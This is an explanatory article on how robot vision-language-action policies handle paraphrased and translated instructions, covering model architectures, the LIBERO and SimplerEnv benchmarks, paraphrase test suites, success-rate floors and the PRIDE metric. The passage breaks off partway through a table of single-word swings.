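# How Rewording and Translating Instructions Affects Robot Policies

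## How a robot policy takes in an instruction

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It is one kind of policy, which in robotics means the trained model that chooses the robot's next action from its current inputs. Most VLAs begin as vision-language models, which have learned from images and text on the web, and engineers then train them further on recordings of robots at work. Web text contains many wordings that robot recordings lack, so a network that has already learned from text containing "stove", "hob" and "cooktop" should not need separate robot training for each word.

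Many VLAs that complete a task almost every time under one wording fail when someone rewords or translates the instruction. The causes lie partly in how these models process text and partly in how people train and test them. The short instruction "turn on the stove" illustrates both.

### From text to movement

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model of seven billion parameters whose design many later policies share or modify. A tokenizer first cuts the instruction into short pieces (words or parts of words) and gives each piece a number. For each number, the network looks up a vector, which is a long list of learned values. The numbers for "stove" and "hob" are unrelated, so any connection between the two words has to come from the learned vectors and the layers that follow. In OpenVLA, these layers belong to the language model Llama 2. The language model in a policy is called its language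 backbone.

A vision encoder cuts the camera picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network called the projector maps these vectors into the same space as the words, and the policy then joins all the vectors into one sequence. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) uses 256 patch vectors per camera and one more for the state of the robot's joints. With two cameras, the sequence contains a handful of vectors for "turn on the stove" and more than five hundred others.

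The backbone combines words and image through an operation called attention. Each position in the sequence computes weights over other positions and takes in a weighted mix of their vectors, and the next layer repeats this on the result. After enough layers, a vector that began as a patch of the image can also carry information from the word "stove". The list of numbers a layer uses to encode its input is called the internal representation at that layer. Two wordings of a request can have quite different representations without causing a problem, as long as both lead to the same movement.

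The last step turns the backbone's output into motion. An OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. The language model produces these numbers the same way it produces words. As *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains, the recipe divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and replaces the 256 least-used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary with the bin numbers.

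Most newer policies have a separate action head instead. In OpenVLA-OFT, the model that came out of the work of Kim, Finn and Liang, a small network maps the backbone's final vectors directly to continuous values. It does so for a "chunk" of eight time steps at once, and the robot executes all eight before the policy computes again. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, use a larger head, an "action expert" of 300 million parameters beside a backbone of three billion. It works by flow matching: it starts from random noise in place of a chunk of 50 actions and refines the noise in ten steps,

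$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta \, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1$$

Here *A* is the chunk, *τ* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions), *v* is the correction the network has learned to make, and *o* is the observation, made up of the images, the instruction and the joint angles. The instruction enters only through *o*. In the successor model, *π0.5* (2025), information likewise flows in one direction, from the backbone to the action expert. The action expert has no other access to the text, so it cannot use the original wording to recover if the backbone encodes "turn on the hob" badly.

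The policy then repeats this cycle. *ActPrune* (2026) explains that a policy usually receives a fixed outside view, a view from the robot's wrist and the instruction at every time step. OpenVLA completes about six cycles a second on a consumer graphics card. The instruction stays the same while the images change, so its importance varies during the task. Once the gripper is halfway to the stove knob, the images alone are enough to identify the task. Kim, Finn and Liang similarly note that when a robot scoops ingredients into a bowl, the instruction may be critical only after the robot has grasped the spoon and has to move to one ingredient or another.

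### Learning from demonstrations

Nobody programs the movement for "turn on the stove". A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, and the computer records the images and the action at each moment. Imitation learning then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action from the recorded images and the instruction. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, supply 50 such demonstrations for each task in their benchmark and write down the quantity that training minimises, the loss. In slightly simplified form, with *K* tasks, it is

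$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{D_k}\Big[\sum_t \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t, w_k),\, a_t\big)\Big]$$

where *D* with index *k* is the set of demonstrations for task *k*, *w* with the same index is the wording that goes with the task, *o* is now only what the robot's sensors record, *a* is the action that the person took, and *ℓ* measures how far the policy's output lies from that action.

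Developers usually train a policy in stages, starting with very large, mixed collections, such as the 970,000 robot episodes used for OpenVLA or the more than 10,000 hours of recordings used for π0. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of demonstrations of the tasks at hand. For LIBERO, that set contains 1,693 episodes and 273,465 frames, according to *Libra-VLA* (2026). The four commonly used LIBERO suites have ten tasks each and one canonical instruction per task, so there are only forty sentences, with an average of nearly 7,000 frames each. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten instructions in the LIBERO-Goal suite use only one name for each object, so the stove is always "the stove". The standard test reuses these ten instructions from training.

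The loss above depends only on the policy's output for the *K* training wordings. Two policies that produce identical actions for those wordings have equal losses, even if, given "switch on the hob", one turns on the stove and the other sends the arm to the wine bottle. The fine-tuning data therefore doesn't favour the better policy. A policy can treat "turn on the stove" as an arbitrary label, equivalent to "task 8", without increasing its loss, as long as it can tell the labels apart. It may not even need the whole sentence. Of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, only one contains "turn", only one contains "push" and only one contains "rack", so each of these words is enough to identify its task. "Stove", however, occurs in three. OpenVLA's loss also covers only the action tokens, so it doesn't measure whether the backbone still has its general knowledge of English.

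If a backbone's pretrained vectors for "hob" and "stove" are close, a policy may handle the new wording even though its training gave it no reason to. But there was early evidence that policies can score well when instructions serve only as task labels. Liu and colleagues replaced the encoded instructions with encodings of strings such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well their policies learned a set of long tasks. They suspected that the sentence encodings had only served to distinguish one task from another. Their policies were small by present standards and did not include a vision-language model.

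The policies that recur in research on wording all learn from demonstrations, though they differ a good deal in size and build:

- OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA after the faster fine-tuning recipe of Kim, Finn and Liang, with about 7.5 billion parameters.
- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins the vision-language model PaliGemma to a flow-matching action expert.
- π0.5 keeps that arrangement and aims at better results in unfamiliar surroundings.
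- VLA-Adapter has only 0.6 billion parameters and no pretraining on robot data, and it feeds the backbone's representations into a compact action module.
- SmolVLA (2025) is a small model meant for affordable robotics.
- X-VLA, with 0.9 billion parameters, uses learnable tokens to encode which type of robot it is controlling.
- Xiaomi-Robotics-0 combines a four-billion-parameter backbone from the Qwen family with a flow-matching action module.

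### LIBERO and SimplerEnv

Trials on real robots are slow and hard to repeat exactly, so most studies of wording use one of two simulators. One of them, LIBERO, places a simulated arm among household objects. Liu and colleagues built its 130 tasks to study whether a robot forgets earlier tasks as it learns new ones. Researchers now use it as a general test for VLAs, mostly through four suites of ten tasks each. The sample instructions below appear in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025).

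| Suite | What differs between tasks | Sample instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the target bowl stands; it always goes on the plate | "pick up the black bowl next to the ramekin…" |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object the robot has to pick up | "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" |
| LIBERO-Goal | Only the goal; objects and layout stay the same | "turn on the stove" |
| LIBERO-Long | Scenes and goals both, in tasks with several stages | "put the white mug on the left plate…" |

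A policy can score highly on these suites without processing any language. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of about 90 million parameters that has no language encoder. It uses a pure label strategy, looking up a learned vector by task number. It completed 99.0% of attempts on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. The first three results are within one percentage point of the best published ones, though Jiang and colleagues tuned the policy for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions. A policy that understands language would score just as high, and the LIBERO score cannot distinguish between the two, so they do not conclude that the leading VLAs lack an understanding of language.

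SimplerEnv, introduced by Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, simulates two real laboratory set-ups so that a policy trained on recordings of a real robot can be tested on a computer. They found that success in the simulation correlated strongly with success on the real robots. Studies of wording mainly use the "Bridge" tasks, named after BridgeData V2, a collection of real demonstrations with a small WidowX arm. *GIFT* (2026) lists the four tasks: put the spoon on the towel, put the carrot on the plate, stack the green block on the yellow one, and put the eggplant in the yellow basket. The scenes are sparse. According to *GRAPE* (2024), the carrot task shows the robot a platform with a plate and a carrot, so there is little it could do with them other than what the instruction asks.

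The stacking scene is an exception because either block could go on top. Jiang and colleagues tested four policies after reversing the instruction to ask for yellow on green. The two weaker policies' performance dropped more than under any other change, while the two stronger ones maintained theirs.

### Success rate and the floor

Both simulators can check automatically whether an attempt succeeded. In LIBERO, each task has a formal condition, such as the stove being on, and the attempt ends in success once that condition is met. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Differences between success rates are in percentage points, so a fall from 98% to 49% is a drop of 49 points, even though the policy succeeds half as often.

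The fewer the attempts, the larger a difference in success rate must be to distinguish it from chance. Kim, Finn and Liang ran 50 attempts per task, or 500 per suite, so one attempt changes a suite's success rate by 0.2 percentage points. The four Bridge tasks have 24 standard attempts each, or 96 in total, so one attempt changes the overall rate by about 1 point. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error from chance alone is roughly 2 points with 500 attempts and 5 points with 96.

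A success rate also needs a baseline. For questions of wording, the right baseline is the floor, which is the success rate with no instruction or a wrong one. It indicates how much the policy can infer about the task from the scene alone.

On LIBERO-Goal the floor should be low, because all ten tasks start from the same scene. Suppose a policy's behaviour does not depend on the words at all, and call the probability that it carries out task 1 *p*₁, the probability that it carries out task 2 *p*₂, and so on. If it carries out at most one task per attempt, these probabilities add up to no more than 1. The test asks for each task equally often, so the expected success rate is

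$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{10}}{10} \le \frac{1}{10}$$

The success rate is the same whether the policy picks a task at random or always turns on the stove. If it always turns on the stove, it succeeds in all 50 attempts at that task and in none of the other 450, which is again 10%. The same arithmetic applies outside simulation. Kim, Finn and Liang gave a two-armed robot a choice of three target objects, and when they removed a component that feeds the instruction into the image encoder, the robot went to the right object 33% of the time.

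If each task has its own scene, a policy can learn to move the carrot whenever it sees a carrot and a plate, and the spoon whenever it sees a spoon and a towel. Its success rate may then be as high as 100% even if it ignores the instruction. Some LIBERO suites come close to this. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT lost only one point on Object without an instruction, compared with 89 points on Goal.

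The two ways of measuring the floor test different things. An empty instruction is an unfamiliar input, so it may lower the score of a policy that could have done the task from the image alone. A wrong instruction is a stricter test of whether the policy follows the words. If the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate" but the simulator checks for a task involving the stove, a policy that follows the instruction should score close to zero, while one that ignores it will get its usual score.

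The floor determines how much we can learn from testing a paraphrase. If a policy succeeds 98% of the time under the canonical instruction and its floor is 10%, its success rate can drop by 88 percentage points when the wording changes. If the floor is 97%, the rate can drop by only one point, so an unchanged success rate is no evidence that the policy understood the paraphrase.

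## Test suites that change only the wording

To measure the effect of wording, researchers keep the scene, the task and the policy the same, replace the canonical instruction with a paraphrase and compare the two success rates. Several test suites do this, and their results differ widely. The average loss is about 3 percentage points in one suite and 25 in another, while in a third every policy lost at least 22. Some researchers have concluded that policies ignore language altogether. The suites define paraphrases differently, but most of the disagreement comes from how much a policy needs the instruction.

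### LIBERO-Para

Kim and colleagues built LIBERO-Para from LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share one scene, by changing only the instructions. They produced 4,092 paraphrases of the ten canonical instructions, 386 to 423 for each, and used them only for testing.

The paraphrases vary along an object axis, which covers how an instruction refers to things, and an action axis, which covers how it expresses what to do. Kim and colleagues took the types on each axis from a linguistic typology of paraphrases and a 1976 classification of how Americans make requests.

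| Axis | What changes | Types | Versions of "turn on the stove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The words for the object | 3 | "the gas stove", "the cooktop", "the cooker" |
| Action | The words for the action | 3 | "carefully turn on", "switch on", "fire up" |
| Action | The sentence structure | 2 | "Go to the stove and turn it on" |
| Action | The directness of the request | 5 | "Could you turn on the stove?", "The stove is still off" |

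A paraphrase uses at most one type from each axis. If "no change" counts as an option on each axis, there are 4 × 11 = 44 combinations, or 43 types without the canonical instruction. Most of these have close to 100 paraphrases. The suite has no spelling mistakes or shortened commands.

Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the paraphrases for each axis separately, then combined them, checking before and after that the meaning was still the same. Fifteen people then judged whether each paraphrase in a random sample of 205 should lead to the same behaviour as the original. A majority said yes for 204 of them, and at least twelve of the fifteen agreed on 183. The disputed cases were mostly indirect requests. Someone who asks "Is the stove heating up?" may only want an answer, so a small part of the measured loss may come from sentences that not everyone takes as requests.

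Kim and colleagues tested seven model configurations with five attempts per paraphrase, or 20,460 attempts per configuration. Success rates were 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points lower than with the canonical instructions.

The size of the drop depends on the mix of paraphrases. More than half of them, 2,127, replace the object's name with another word. OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal alone, succeeded in 90.0% of attempts when the paraphrase kept the object's name and in 41.7% when it didn't, for an overall rate of 64.7%. If only one request in ten used a new name, the same two rates would give about 85% overall, and the drop from the canonical 97.9% would shrink from 33 points to 13. LIBERO-Para gives its paraphrase types roughly equal weight so that researchers can compare them, so its overall figure is not an estimate of how often a robot would fail in everyday use.

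With so many attempts, chance differences between attempts move a success rate by only about 0.3 points. But all the attempts belong to ten tasks, and Kim and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each configuration. In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a policy on English and Greek instructions three times, changing only the random seed. Its success rate on ten tasks varied by 1.0 point in English and 31.6 points in Greek. If unfamiliar English wordings affect policies at all like a weakly learned language does, a gap of a few points between two configurations on LIBERO-Para means little. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for a drop of more than 22 points in all seven configurations.

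### Weighting success by distance

A success rate counts every paraphrase equally, so a policy gets no more credit for succeeding on "Is the range hot yet?" than on "carefully turn on the stove". Kim and colleagues therefore propose a second score, PRIDE (Paraphrase Robustness Index in Robotic Instructional DEviation), which gives more weight to paraphrases further from the canonical instruction. They calculate this distance from two similarities.

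Keyword similarity compares the content words and leaves out words such as "the". A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each word into a vector *e*. For each of the *n* content words *o* in the original, the calculation finds the most similar content word *p* in the paraphrase, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and then takes the average:

$$S_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, \cos\big(e(o_i), e(p_j)\big)$$

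If the paraphrase keeps all the original content words, the result is 1, however many words it adds.

Structural similarity compares the grammar. A parser turns each sentence into a tree, in which every word hangs from the word it depends on. The labels in the tree are parts of speech and grammatical relations, so the choice of words matters little. The tree edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one tree into the other. Dividing it by the total number of nodes in the two trees corrects for sentence length:

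$$S_T = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TED}(T_O, T_P)}{|T_O| + |T_P|}$$

"Turn on the stove" has four nodes, and adding "carefully" makes five. The two versions have nine nodes in total, so the one insertion gives a structural distance of 1/9, or 0.11.

The paraphrase distance combines the two similarities:

$$PD = 1 - \big(\alpha S_K + (1-\alpha) S_T\big)$$

Kim and colleagues set *α* to 0.5, so keywords and grammar count equally in the paraphrase distance. "Carefully turn on the stove" has a keyword distance of 0 and a structural distance of 0.11, so its paraphrase distance is about 0.06. "Is the range hot yet?" has a keyword distance of 0.70 and a structural distance of 0.60, so its paraphrase distance is 0.65.

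A successful attempt earns its paraphrase distance and a failed one earns nothing. Kim and colleagues describe the overall score as success weighted by difficulty and report it on the same scale as the success rate, which implies dividing by the total distance:

$$\mathrm{PRIDE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i PD_i\, s_i}{\sum_i PD_i}$$

Here *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose a policy passes a paraphrase at distance 0.1 and fails one at distance 0.4. Its success rate is 50%, but its PRIDE score is 100 × 0.1/0.5 = 20. If the results were reversed, its success rate would still be 50%, but its PRIDE score would be 80.

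Rearranging the formula shows what separates the two scores:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PRIDE}}{100} = \bar{s} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(PD, s)}{\overline{PD}}$$

The bars denote averages. If success is unrelated to distance, the covariance is zero and PRIDE equals the success rate. If a policy fails more often on distant paraphrases, the covariance is negative and PRIDE is lower. In the example, the covariance is −0.075 and the average distance is 0.25, so PRIDE is 0.3 below the success rate of 0.5.

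PRIDE was lower than the success rate for all seven configurations, by 8.4% to 22.0% in relative terms. VLA-Adapter had the largest gap, with a success rate of 46.3% and a PRIDE score of 36.1, and π0.5 had the smallest, with 71.4% and 65.4. In this comparison, PRIDE shows how much a policy's successes depend on easy paraphrases, but it ranks the seven configurations in the same order as the success rate does.

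### Distance and difficulty

PRIDE is based on the assumption that paraphrases become harder as their distance from the original instruction grows. Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing the average distance of each paraphrase type with its success rate. The correlation was negative for every configuration, ranging from −0.671 to −0.877. Squaring these values shows that distance accounts for 45% to 77% of the variation in success rate among paraphrase types.

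In the examples chosen for the paper, PRIDE's distance also did better than older measures. METEOR, a score designed for machine translation, gives "carefully open the middle drawer of the cabinet" and "Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer" the same distance, 0.01. PRIDE gives them 0.03 and 0.25. The average success rates for these two types of change were 90.8% and 80.2%.

Policies sometimes do better on a rewording that is farther from the original instruction. Replacing only the object's name with a common synonym gives an average distance of 0.11 and a success rate of 71.8%, while splitting the request into two steps, as in "Go to the stove and turn it on", gives an average distance of 0.21 and a success rate of 80.2%. The distance measure gives keywords and grammar equal weight, which is a poor fit for policies that depend heavily on the object's name.

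The choice of *α* can also change the ranking of models with close scores. As *α* rises from 0 to 1, where only keywords count, the scores of all seven configurations fall at different rates. At the default setting, the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites scores higher than X-VLA, but X-VLA overtakes it when *α* reaches about 0.9.

The parser can introduce errors. "Turn on the range" has the same grammar as "turn on the stove", so its structural distance should be 0, but Kim and colleagues list it as 0.38, equivalent to three edits among eight nodes. The parser may have parsed "on the range" as a location. Such cases are probably uncommon, because object synonyms of this type have an average structural distance of only 0.05. A more basic limitation is that Sentence-BERT and the parser play no part in controlling the robot. How hard the word "range" is for a policy depends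 on the policy's own vectors and how fine-tuning changed them.

### Other ways to vary the wording

Older tests don't sort their paraphrases by type. CALVIN, a simulated benchmark from 2021, gives the robot chains of instructions in a shared scene, including rephrased ones. As in LIBERO-Goal, the robot can't work out its task from the scene alone. However, as Kim and colleagues point out, CALVIN treats each paraphrase as just a different sentence, so researchers can't trace a failure to a particular kind of rewording.

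*LADEV* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a test platform built on SimplerEnv. A language model paraphrases each instruction, for example turning "pick up apple" into "grasp apple" or "can you lift the apple". Sentence-BERT then compares each paraphrase with the original, and the platform keeps only those above a similarity threshold. Wang and colleagues generated 100 scenes for each of four tasks, with one to four randomly chosen objects, and ran each scene with the standard instruction and with one of ten paraphrases. They applied the platform to seven policies.

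This design makes it easy to test many scenes, but it may underestimate the effect of wording. The filter can discard valid paraphrases because they look too different from the original, and policies tend to fail on such paraphrases in LIBERO-Para. Also, when a scene contains only one object to pick up, the policy hardly needs the command to name it.

Embodied Red Teaming, a method from 2024, searches for the instructions on which a policy is least likely to succeed, whereas a fixed suite estimates the policy's average probability of success over a list of wordings chosen beforehand. The search can reveal a dangerous weakness that an average would hide. But a low success rate on the instructions it finds is weak evidence of how often ordinary paraphrases fail, and it isn't comparable with a result from LIBERO-Para.

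Three other suites include rewording among several changes to the test. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) vary the objects' appearance and positions, the surroundings, the wording and the task itself. They separate paraphrases from instructions for a different task, and they tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 attempts per task.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven aspects of the test one at a time, including the camera position, the lighting and the instruction. A language model rewrites the instructions by adding irrelevant context, replacing the names of objects with descriptions, or changing how much reasoning the request calls for. In the paper's example of replacing names, the plate becomes a "flat surface used for holding food" and the stove becomes an area for adjusting the cooking heat, which is hardly how a person would talk to a robot.

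An example of added context is "before turning on the burner, push the plate to the front of the stove". The added clause mentions a second action, turning on the stove, which is itself a LIBERO-Goal task. A policy that turned on the stove would fail the test, even though it had responded to part of the instruction. The losses in LIBERO-Plus therefore combine the effects of unfamiliar wording, unnatural wording and sometimes distracting content.

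In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five policies on a new set of 2,520 demonstrations covering 600 tasks. They then tested the policies at five levels of difficulty, each adding to the changes in the previous level. The first four levels move objects, rearrange the scene and change what things look like. The fifth also rewords the instruction, using synonyms, shorter phrasing, a different word order, a change between active and passive, or redundant description. The effect of wording is the difference between results at the fourth and fifth levels.

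### Why the results seem to conflict

In the LIBERO-Plus test suite, rewording the instructions lowered the ten policies' scores by between 14.0 and 49.7 points, with an average drop of 25.3. Yet in their abstract, Fei and colleagues describe the policies as "largely insensitive to language variations" and add that they tend to ignore instructions completely.

Part of the explanation is that "insensitive" is relative. Moving the camera lowered the same policies' success rates by about 62 points on average, and changing the robot's starting position lowered them by about 60. Of the seven changes, only new backgrounds had a smaller effect than rewording. The 25-point drop from rewording is small by comparison, but it still means that about one attempt in four now fails because of the wording.

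The rest of the explanation lies in the averaging. LIBERO-Plus pools all four LIBERO suites, and the results for each suite look very different. These are the success rates in percent with reworded instructions:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one copy per suite | 80.5 | 99.0 | 53.2 | 87.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 92.7 | 98.5 | 47.6 | 88.3 |
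| π0 | 58.8 | 70.0 | 39.3 | 68.4 |

Seven of the ten policies did worst on Goal out of the four suites. The numbers slightly understate the policies' performance because Fei and colleagues first removed test cases that all or most policies solved. For OpenVLA-OFT, this lowered the average under rewording from 81.5% to 79.5%, far too little to explain the gap between Object and Goal.

On Object, OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well with no instruction as with the right one, so its 99.0% with rewritten instructions is no evidence that it interpreted them correctly. On Goal, where it needs the instruction, it succeeded about half the time. Its 64.7% on LIBERO-Para, which uses the same scene as Goal and milder paraphrases, is consistent with this result.

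Fei and colleagues ran two more experiments to test whether the policies use language at all. In one, they left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on Object, and they report a significant loss only on Long. This is hard to reconcile with the 89-point loss that Chen and colleagues measured for the same policy on LIBERO-Goal.

In the other experiment, Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the Object scenes, for example the butter instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the cases they examined, the robot fetched the object it had learned to fetch in that scene. This is strong evidence that the policies ignore the words in those scenes. They can't be ignoring the words in LIBERO-Goal, because they could not then reach 98% success with the canonical instructions. The claim about insensitivity to language is missing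 from the abstract of Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026), *LIBERO-Plus*, the version that appeared at a computer vision conference in June 2026.

Newer policies lose less on LIBERO-Plus, but averaging over the four suites can still hide a large loss on one of them. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that scores 98.2% on the original tasks and 91.2% under the language changes of LIBERO-Plus, an average loss of 7 points. If the whole loss came from the Goal suite, the loss there would be about 28 points.

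Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO paper contains a similar contradiction. The introduction reports "severe sensitivity" to even minimal paraphrasing, while the discussion of results attributes the policies' apparent stability under new instructions to overfitting. These claims could both be true of different scenes, and the paper notes that robustness to rewording varies with the policy and the suite. In one demonstration, "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" is replaced with a string of random letters, and the arm follows nearly the same path as before. LIBERO-Object is made up of this kind of task, putting a named grocery item in a basket, and even a blank instruction does little harm there. When a policy performs as well in a scene with a nonsense instruction, its success with a paraphrase in that scene is not evidence that it understands the wording.

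Kirouane and colleagues tested their policies on a suite in which each scene has only one trained goal. With Greek instructions, the success rate was 84.6%. As a control, they gave each task the Greek instruction for a different task, and the success rate was still 82.6%. At most 2 of the 84.6 points can have come from following the instruction, so the high score doesn't show that the policies had learned Greek. On a suite with ten goals, wrong instructions reduced the success rate to between 0.8% and 4.4%, depending on the training run.

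How high the floor can be depends on the number of tasks per scene. Suppose a policy recognises the scene, ignores the instruction and always carries out one of the tasks it has learned there. If the test asks for every task equally often, the policy is right once per scene in each round of tasks, so its expected success rate is

$$\text{floor} = \frac{\text{number of scenes}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

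This gives a floor of 10% for LIBERO-Goal. Kirouane and colleagues put the floor at 22% for a suite of ninety tasks, although a policy choosing at random among all ninety would be right only 1.1% of the time. According to Wang and colleagues, the original LIBERO has an average of 2.6 tasks per scene, which gives a floor of 38%, and the training data for LIBERO-X has six, which gives 17%.

On LIBERO-X, rewording lowered the average success rate of the five policies by only 3.26 points, the smallest loss reported for any of these suites. Wang and colleagues call this modest. But the earlier changes had already brought the average down to about 11.5%, so the policies lost 28% of their remaining successes. That is a larger proportion than the smallest loss on LIBERO-Para, where a policy that started at 98.8% dropped 22.8 points, or 23% of its successes.

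To compare suites fairly, we can ask how much of the success that depends on the instruction survives the paraphrase:

$$R = \frac{\text{success with paraphrase} - \text{floor}}{\text{success with canonical instruction} - \text{floor}}$$

For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Para, Chen and colleagues' result without an instruction suggests a floor of about 9%, which gives *R* = (64.7 − 9)/(97.9 − 9), or about 63%. On LIBERO-Object, the canonical instruction raises success by only about one percentage point over no instruction. The denominator is then so small that chance results in a few attempts could move *R* from 0 to 100%, so no set of paraphrases can measure robustness to wording in those scenes.

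## Replacing one word with a synonym

The largest losses in LIBERO-Para come from paraphrases that replace the name of an object, such as "range" for "stove". Kim and colleagues compared these with paraphrases that keep the name and change something else. The gap was 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points, depending on the policy. These are the success rates in percent:

| Policy | Canonical instruction | Name kept | Name replaced | Gap (kept − replaced) |
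|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 96.1 | 90.4 | 39.4 | 51.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 97.9 | 90.0 | 41.7 | 48.3 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 66.2 | 29.1 | 37.1 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 80.2 | 46.1 | 34.1 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 32.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 89.4 | 63.8 | 25.6 |
| π0.5, only the action head trained | 78.6 | 50.0 | 30.2 | 19.8 |

Both groups of paraphrases contain nearly the same mix of action wordings, so the gap is due to the names. The gap is smallest for a version of π0.5 whose backbone was frozen during fine-tuning (its weights did not change). That is a little misleading, because this policy had fewer successes to lose, and new names still eliminated 40% of its remaining successes. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 lost 29%, the smallest share of the seven.

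Some policies also do worse when words other than names change. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate barely drops until the name changes, but VLA-Adapter's drops 32 points even when the name stays the same. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) wrote one paraphrase for each LIBERO-Goal task and kept almost all the nouns, as in "switch the stove on". Across 100 attempts per wording, success fell from 96% to 90% for π0.5, from 94% to 56% for VLA-Adapter and from 92% to 7% for SmolVLA.

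The table also overstates the effect of replacing one word, because most paraphrases with a new object name change the action wording too. In LIBERO-Para, 161 paraphrases replace only object names, and some of them replace two. Average success on these is about 71%, compared with 95% for the canonical instructions. Success differs little between general synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", and names that fit only in context, such as "container" for "bowl".

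Each kind of change does more harm when the other is also made. Going by the averages that Kim and colleagues report, rewording the action lowers the score by about 16 points if the name stays the same, but by about 29 points if the name has also changed. This may be because a policy can recognise a task from the remaining familiar words, and a second change leaves fewer of them.

### Why names matter more than verbs

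Verb synonyms, such as "switch on" for "turn on", reduce success less than new object names do. Averaged over all object wordings, verb synonyms reduce success from 82.7% to about 65%, while new object names reduce it by about 35 points on average.

Kim and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a robot arm at a table can perform only a few kinds of action, such as picking up, placing, pushing and opening, and that most objects allow only one or two of them. A policy that recognises the object can therefore often infer the action. There are many more objects than actions, and people have several names for each object, but the LIBERO-Goal training instructions use only one.

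The ten instructions fit this explanation. If we delete the verbs, all ten are still different ("the bowl on the plate", "the wine bottle on the rack" and so on). If we delete the object names instead, three instructions become "put on" and two become "put on top of", so half are no longer unique. Object names may therefore matter partly because of how this test is designed. If a robot had to both open and close the same drawer, misunderstanding a verb could do as much harm as misunderstanding a noun.

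*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four small language models doing science tasks in a text-only simulation. Object synonyms reduced their average score from 50.9 to 29.9, while most rewordings of the action left it between 50.4 and 52.2. Vision can't explain the difference here, but the verbs were again partly redundant, because each instruction had several steps and the unchanged steps still named the required actions.

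Kim and colleagues conclude that policies match surface keywords and don't understand which object the words refer to. The 71% success rate with new names is consistent with this conclusion, even though it is far above the 10% floor. The word "turn" is enough to identify the stove task, so a policy could succeed at "turn on the range" without knowing what a range is. The loss from new names was small for English nouns in the policy that Kirouane and colleagues trained, so a large loss isn't inevitable.

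### Searching for single-edit swings

Averages over hundreds of paraphrases hide the effect of individual words. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for pairs of phrasings of the same task that differ by one edit and have significantly different success rates, which they call single-edit swings. They tested π0 fine-tuned on Bridge recordings and π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO. The π0 model had already trained on several phrasings of each task, which is the usual remedy for sensitivity to wording.

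Their search began with a large collection of rephrasings for each task. A language model proposed sets of phrases that differ by one edit, and Watts and Cui then ran each phrase many times in simulation. For π0, they used 24 layouts of the objects and ran each three times, which makes 72 attempts per phrase. For π0.5, they used 50 layouts once each. They kept a set if the best and worst phrases differed significantly in a two-proportion z test:

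$$z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,\cdot\, 2/n}}$$

Here *p̂*₁ and *p̂*₂ are the two success rates, *p̂* is their average and *n* is the number of attempts per phrase. A difference counts as significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when the wording has no effect. For success rates around 50%, this requires a gap of about 16 percentage points with 72 attempts per phrase and 20 with 50 attempts per phrase. For π0.5, Watts and Cui also required a gap of at least 18 percentage points.

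They ended up with 26 sets for π0 and 15 for π0.5. The most striking example is a LIBERO stove that π0.5 turned on in 100% of attempts when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". These are some of the swings they report, with a column for whether each would survive a stricter test, explained below:

| Policy | Edit | Change in success (points) | Passes stricter test? |
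|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "stove" → "hot plate" | −98 | Yes |
| π0.5 | "plate" → "dish" | −56 | Yes |
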